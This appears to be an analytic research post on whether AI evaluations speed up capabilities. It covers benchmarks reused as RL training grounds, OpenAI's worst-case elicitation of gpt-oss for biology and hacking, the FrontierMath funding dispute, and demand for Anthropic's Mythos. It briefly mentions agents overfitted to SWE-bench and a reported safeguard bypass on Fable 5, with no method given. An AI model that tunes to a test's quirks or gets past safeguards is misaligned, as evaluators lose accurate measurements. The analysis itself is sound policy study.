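The Carnegie Mellon grant seems to have produced the benchmark described in *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024). It simulates a small software company with AI-generated colleagues and sets agents 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management and finance. The best model completed about 30%. This was mostly measurement, as Nadeau had expected. However, Xu and colleagues ran every model in OpenHands, so the charity also paid for a detailed account of where that agent fails. Another group later built *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test that uses the same simulated company.

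Narasimhan, at Princeton, co-wrote *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which thanks Open Philanthropy. It tests whether agents can fix faults in visual software, such as a map that displays wrongly. Some of the work went into building a better agent. The team adapted its own agent, SWE-agent, which solved 12% of the tasks, compared with 6% for the next best system.

The team also found that other people had fitted their agents closely to the original SWE-bench, which uses only the programming language Python. Several leading agents could not handle the new tasks, which use JavaScript, without major changes. One solved none of a set of practice tasks until the team rewrote part of the agent. Some of what the builders had made for the published test was of little use for anything else.

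According to Coefficient Giving, other grants from the call funded Cybench and LAB-Bench, which the British and American government institutes ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. For these two benchmarks, at least, the commenter was too pessimistic.

OpenAI later used both LAB-Bench and Cybench in its worst-case study of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on one part of LAB-Bench, adapted another part as a test, and used Cybench to decide when to stop the hacking training. They wanted to estimate a risk, but a developer who wanted to sell a better biology model could use the same public questions in the same way.

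### Tests that became training grounds

An agent task already comes with a program that scores the result, so a developer can train on it with very little change by using the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a major trend toward this kind of training among coding-agent researchers. It lists SWE-Gym (2,438 tasks), R2E-Gym (more than 8,000) and SWE-smith (50,000).

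*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of a benchmark turning into training material, because it came from the team behind SWE-bench. The team automatically put faults into 128 working software projects and kept each fault that made one of the project's own tests fail, so that a model could practise repairing it. The whole collection cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

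They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt thousands of the repairs, and trained an open model on 5,016 of its successful attempts. The open model's score on a human-checked version of SWE-bench rose by 33.4 points, to 40.2%. None of the training tasks came from the 12 projects that SWE-bench tests models on.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself scored 58.2% in the same scaffold. The open model had learned by imitating a stronger one, so this work did more to help freely available models catch up than to improve the best models. People who want a capable model that nobody can monitor or withdraw gained more from it than companies with leading models did.

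The benchmark grants don't deserve all the blame for this. The SWE-smith team thanks both Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but doesn't say which grant it used. Open Philanthropy's money may have paid for part of the work of turning the test into a training tool, but SWE-bench itself appeared in October 2023, a month before Open Philanthropy asked for proposals.

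### Who had the methods first

Techniques have moved in both directions between testers and developers. In *OpenHands*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) took some of their agent's file-editing tools from SWE-agent, which came from the Princeton benchmark team. But the OpenHands project had started after its developers saw Devin, a commercial coding agent. When Carnegie Mellon needed an agent for its grant-funded benchmark, it used OpenHands. So a method could pass from a benchmark team to a company's agent and back into a benchmark within a year or so, with some of the same people involved throughout.

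METR's review of the gpt-oss study is a more direct case of a tester advising a developer. METR recommended training the model on biology data that more closely resembled one of the hardest tests, and OpenAI did so. The advice improved the risk estimate, and there is no sign that OpenAI used it in a product. The model still scored below the experts on that test.

Christiano argued that keeping quiet about useful techniques would not hide them for long, because other people would find them independently. The training environments for coding agents partly support this, since different groups built SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith in quick succession. But SWE-Gym extended SWE-bench's method of collecting tasks, and SWE-smith also started from SWE-bench, so it is harder to say how soon anyone would have built such environments if that test had not been published.

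The difference in effort between testers and developers also supports Christiano's view. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in METR's original time-horizon study. A company with 100 engineers improving its coding agent does three engineer-weeks of work in a little over an hour. One forum commenter added that METR's tuning had gained less than waiting six months for developers to train their models better would have. A small team can still have an idea that a large one misses, but for abilities that customers pay for, testers probably make most methods available only slightly sooner than developers would have.

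Independent discovery of a method is much less certain when few people are looking for it. Companies have no commercial reason to work out how to get the most weapons-related help from a model, and Wallace and colleagues thought that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. A tester could well be the first to find such a method, and years might pass before anyone else did. The proposals to withhold elicitation methods are therefore strongest for biology and weakest for ordinary coding scaffolds, which companies are already improving for their own reasons.

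## Who comes to want more capable systems once their abilities are measured

Critics of measurement expect published results to create groups with a stake in more capable AI. A bank that reads about a model's hacking ability might ask to use the model, press developers to build a stronger one, or ask the government to keep such models away from criminals. A request for access is only weak evidence for the critics' view, because a bank can want to use an existing model without wanting a stronger one built. The fullest record of such requests concerns Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic published the model's hacking results and then let only about 50 organisations use it.

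### The rush for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it was fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nine days after the announcement, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing how other agencies could get the model. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electric grid and the financial system, and Mythos could show them weaknesses in both. One official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and admitted that they were working. Axios reported that agencies across the government were "clamoring" for the model by the end of April.

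This is partly what critics predicted, because evidence of a dangerous capability improved a developer's standing with a customer that had tried to drop it. But officials already wanted Anthropic's models before Mythos. At the height of the quarrel, a Defense official told Axios that the talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good".

Anthropic was planning to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos when the White House asked it not to, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The request restrained Anthropic, but a government that only wanted an advantage would have made the same request.

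Some agencies that wanted Mythos didn't get access to it. In Defense One's *Feds want Mythos* (2026), a source complained that federal technology chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked" from the model even though private companies could use it. Another source thought access was no "magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to check each flaw and decide what to do about it. Some technology chiefs worked with industry to repair known flaws faster instead of waiting for access. For them, the news about Mythos created demand for ordinary security work as well as for AI.

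European officials made similar requests. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted to prevent misuse of the model but also wanted "all relevant institutions" to have it (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). He worried that banks without it would be at a competitive disadvantage. Michael Theurer, the central bank's chief supervisor, told Reuters that European banks needed the model to protect themselves (*EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026). Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also demanded access (The Next Web, *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*).

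Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, around the start of June, but ENISA had to wait until about September to use it. By then, ENISA already had two OpenAI models.

### How much of the demand came from the test results

How much publishing the results increased demand depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it had put Mythos Preview on sale without publishing any hacking results, customers would have discovered the ability by using the model, perhaps within weeks, and banks would still have wanted it, only a little later. If Anthropic had withheld the model and said nothing, almost nobody outside the company would have known to ask for it, so compared with that case, publication created nearly all of the demand.

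Keeping the results private could not have held demand back for long, though. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos on the British institute's simulated attack. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic hoped to sell those tools, so this is partly a sales forecast, but the same organisations would have a real need for them once attackers had similar models. Most of the demand for access would therefore probably have come without the results, only later.

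Restricting Mythos also created demand for European equivalents, which selling it openly might have avoided. *Europe urged to build rival AI after Anthropic's Mythos debut* (Gülen, 2026) reports that European cybersecurity officials told Politico Europe urgently needed its own "superhacking" technology. In May, members of the European Parliament from most of the main groups called for investment in European systems. One wanted "equivalent firepower", and another wanted access to Mythos "at any cost" (Agence Europe, *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*).

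These calls come closest to what critics of measurement fear. Nobody in the debate asked for a model stronger than Mythos, but a European developer trying to match it would add another competitor to the race. Some members also wanted limits. One said that models able to attack computer systems must not be freely available without supervision, and another wanted officials to certify AI security tools.

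The example of the French developer Mistral shows why such calls are a poor guide to their effect on a company. According to Retail Banker International, Mistral had been working with its banking clients on tools to find security flaws before Mythos appeared, and was now preparing a standard version to offer more widely. Its partnership with the bank BNP Paribas began in 2023, as BNP Paribas (2026) noted when it renewed the agreement for three years. The Next Web nevertheless wrote that the standoff over Mythos had prompted the two companies to begin work on a European alternative. Mythos probably gave Mistral a larger market for something it was already making.

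### Security experts and the June controls

In June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models with hacking abilities. Many people whose job is to stop hackers objected. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking officials to lift the controls. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the letter had 54 signatures after two days. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported that it had nearly 150 by June 16.

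The signatories argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could find the same kinds of flaw, so the controls hurt defenders more than attackers. Security experts also feared that developers would remove useful abilities from future models to avoid punishment. Some signatories had a commercial interest because they worked for companies that sell security products. The signatories still asked the government for an open and scientific way of assessing AI risks, which would need more testing.

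Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and was one of the first users of Mythos Preview, so it stood to gain from wide sales. Yet its report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards helped bring about the controls. Amazon may not have intended this. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the flaw on a call with White House officials scheduled to discuss something else. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that it was unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Axios did not name the at least five other companies that called officials, so it is hard to tell whether they were worried customers or competitors.

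When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to let federal officials test new frontier models before release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

### What evaluators depend on

Evaluators could gain from stronger AI if developers paid them or if their work depended on developers' goodwill. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of them internally, which leaves about two outside evaluations per card. Developers had helped fund some of the outside groups. Most of the outside evaluators' funding came from a small set of charities, companies and governments, so a group that lost one funder might have few others to turn to.

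METR has tried to avoid depending financially on the leading AI companies. It runs on donations but cannot accept them from those companies' employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it had never taken payment from the companies for running evaluations. METR still competes with them for staff, because it needs people who understand how the newest models work.

METR says the companies also give it access to models and free tokens. The Next Web reported in June that Mythos cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, one attempt at each of 71 hacking challenges would cost between about $89,000 and $444,000 if every attempt used the British institute's full limit of 50 million tokens. A tester that lost its free tokens could still pay for access to some models, though not unreleased ones, but it might have to run much smaller tests.

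This dependence gives evaluators a reason to be polite to developers, as Alfour complained, but not much reason to want stronger models. Evaluators need new models to test, but developers already produce them faster than evaluators can write tasks hard enough to measure them. Funders and journalists may reward alarming results, as Leicht argued, but an evaluator can also win attention by calling for limits.

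### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a developer paying for a test and then using it. The test consists of very hard mathematics problems, so it doesn't measure dangerous abilities. The case can show how money affects people who build tests, but not whether testing for dangerous abilities makes models more dangerous.

OpenAI commissioned 300 math problems for the FrontierMath benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned all the problems and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its funder, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model that December. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: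 OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored less than 2%.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch later acknowledged that its contract allowed it to tell them an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have done so more systematically. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* argues that several contributors cared about AI safety and might have refused if they had known OpenAI would have exclusive access. One contributor, who had guessed the sponsor from the start, thought the project advanced capabilities more, relative to safety, than their other research did. They drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later thought that staying had been right.

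OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics replied that it could still run the test whenever it liked and keep whichever training methods raised the score. The 50 problems with hidden solutions offer little protection against this, and they are too few to catch moderate cheating. If a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems, it would have to score about 13 points lower on those 50 before luck became an unlikely explanation for the gap.

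One reader doubted that the access helped OpenAI much, because the company could have hired mathematicians itself with little delay. It could have afforded the fees, since Epoch paid roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, or at most about $300,000 for 300 problems. But some mathematicians might have refused to write problems for OpenAI directly. If so, Epoch's reputation as an independent group gave OpenAI access to work it could not easily have bought itself.

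OpenAI then commissioned harder problems from Epoch AI. When a test becomes too easy for a model, the developer wants a new one, and the people who built the old one have the experience to make it. Testers paid for this work have a financial interest in AI progress, whatever they think of it. Epoch says it takes no position on AI policy, so FrontierMath is not a case of a safety group changing its aims.

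### The trade in training tasks

Companies that train agents buy large numbers of practice tasks that a program can score. Someone who has built a good benchmark already knows how to write them.

In April 2025, three months after the FrontierMath dispute, Tamay Besiroglu announced a company, Mechanize. He had been Epoch's associate director and had apologised to the contributors on its behalf. His co-founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had also worked at Epoch. Mechanize set out to build simulated workplaces in which developers can train and test agents, and it eventually aimed to automate all work. Its investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the pilot version of FrontierMath.

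So people did move from measuring AI to selling training tasks. Measuring AI may not be what made them want to automate work, since people already excited by that prospect might choose to work at Epoch. Their experience there probably made them better at building what developers would pay for. They also came from a group that studied AI progress in general, so their case is weaker evidence about people who test whether AI can help with weapons or hacking.

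Methods for building benchmarks were also used to make training tasks. The SWE-bench team, for example, built SWE-smith and gave its training tasks away instead of selling them. Developers would have needed practice tasks even if nobody had published a benchmark, so benchmark builders did not create the demand, though they probably made the supply larger and better.

### Government institutes that dropped the word "safety"

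Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it would promote American innovation and test AI systems for national security threats.

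Politics explains these changes better than test results do. On his first day back in office, President Trump scrapped the order requiring developers to share their safety-test results with the government, Meyer reported. In January 2025, the British government promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy. Both institutes got their new names at least ten months before Mythos Preview appeared.

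A focus on security need not weaken dangerous capability evaluations, because hacking and weapons are security problems. A focus on competitiveness is more worrying. CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 showed both how dangerous a freely available model was and how far a Chinese developer trailed American ones. An official could use the same results to argue for safeguards or that American companies could not risk slowing down.

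### People with a stake in limits

Measurement also gives some officials a role that depends on thresholds. After the June controls, an administration official told Axios that any new model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first, to make sure that the national security agencies had strengthened their own defences. The official was promising delay more than permanent limits, but the officials who check each model now have a reason to keep the threshold and the tests behind it.

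A European Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, it would secure access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A regulator with that power depends less on a company's goodwill than METR does.

Insurers could have a more direct financial interest in restraint. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their judgement of a model. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for a $1 billion cyberattack and estimates the yearly chance of a claim at 0.1%. Its expected cost is $1 million a year. If it raised its estimate to 0.5% after a test, the expected cost would rise to $5 million, and it would want a higher premium. A safeguard that cut the chance to 0.2% would then be worth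 about $3 million a year to the developer.

The insurer would also want accurate tests, because a result that understated the danger would cost it money. But a disaster that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would bankrupt it long before it had paid for the harm, so its premiums would reflect only part of the danger from the most capable models.
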